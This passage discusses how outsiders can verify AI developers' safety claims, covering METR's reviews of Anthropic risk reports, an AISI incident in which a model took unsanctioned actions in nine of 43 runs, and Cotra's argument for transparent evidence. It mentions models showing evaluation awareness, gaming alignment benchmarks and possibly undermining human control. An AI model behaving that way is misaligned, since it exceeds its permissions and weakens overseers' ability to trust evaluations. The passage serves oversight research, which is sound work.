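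In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, based on an unredacted version. It mainly disagreed about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which is how likely the assessment was to detect misalignment if there was any (s in the clean-reading calculation). METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the assessment. Finding little misalignment is strong evidence of safety only if the assessment would have found more if more existed.

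The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the August report raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR published its review of the section on this risk on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's verdict as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

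These two judgments are compatible, because a reader can agree that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, perhaps because it lacks the necessary abilities or because other safeguards would stop it, without accepting every step of the developer's argument. However, the review does not confirm any reading of the model's activations. Reviewers working from a report can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it describes, but they would need the readings and some way to produce new ones to check whether a probe's threshold was right or whether an NLA's description had no basis in the activations.

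Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. This is reassuring about this review, but a veto could still affect which reviews the public sees.

METR had much better access for its November review of a different section of the report, on the risk that AI will speed up AI research. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The extra access let METR examine the evidence behind the company's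 judgment, though we can't tell from one example how much it changed METR's conclusion, especially since the subject was different.

Outsiders can learn still more by running the model themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October alongside an independent AISI report on the same behavior. Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 evaluation runs with that model. AISI had produced the original runs and later ran its own replications, so it didn't have to rely on Anthropic's description of what the model did. In a comparable check for internal readings, outsiders would prepare some models with hidden plans and some without, have the developer apply its method without knowing which were which, and publish the results.

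In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that the science is not ready for the usual discussion of verifying safety cases. She says companies' current claims are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark only because its training taught it to game the benchmark. She therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions, rival developers can copy methods that work, and the public can judge whether the evaluators are competent.

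Cotra acknowledges that complete openness isn't practical. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but didn't include its prompts or code. For an internal reading, a developer could publish the alarm threshold, the false alarm rate on ordinary conversations, every description that set off an alarm, and the planted plans that the method missed, all without releasing the model's weights. Unless outsiders had chosen the test models themselves, they would still have to trust that the developer had reported every miss.
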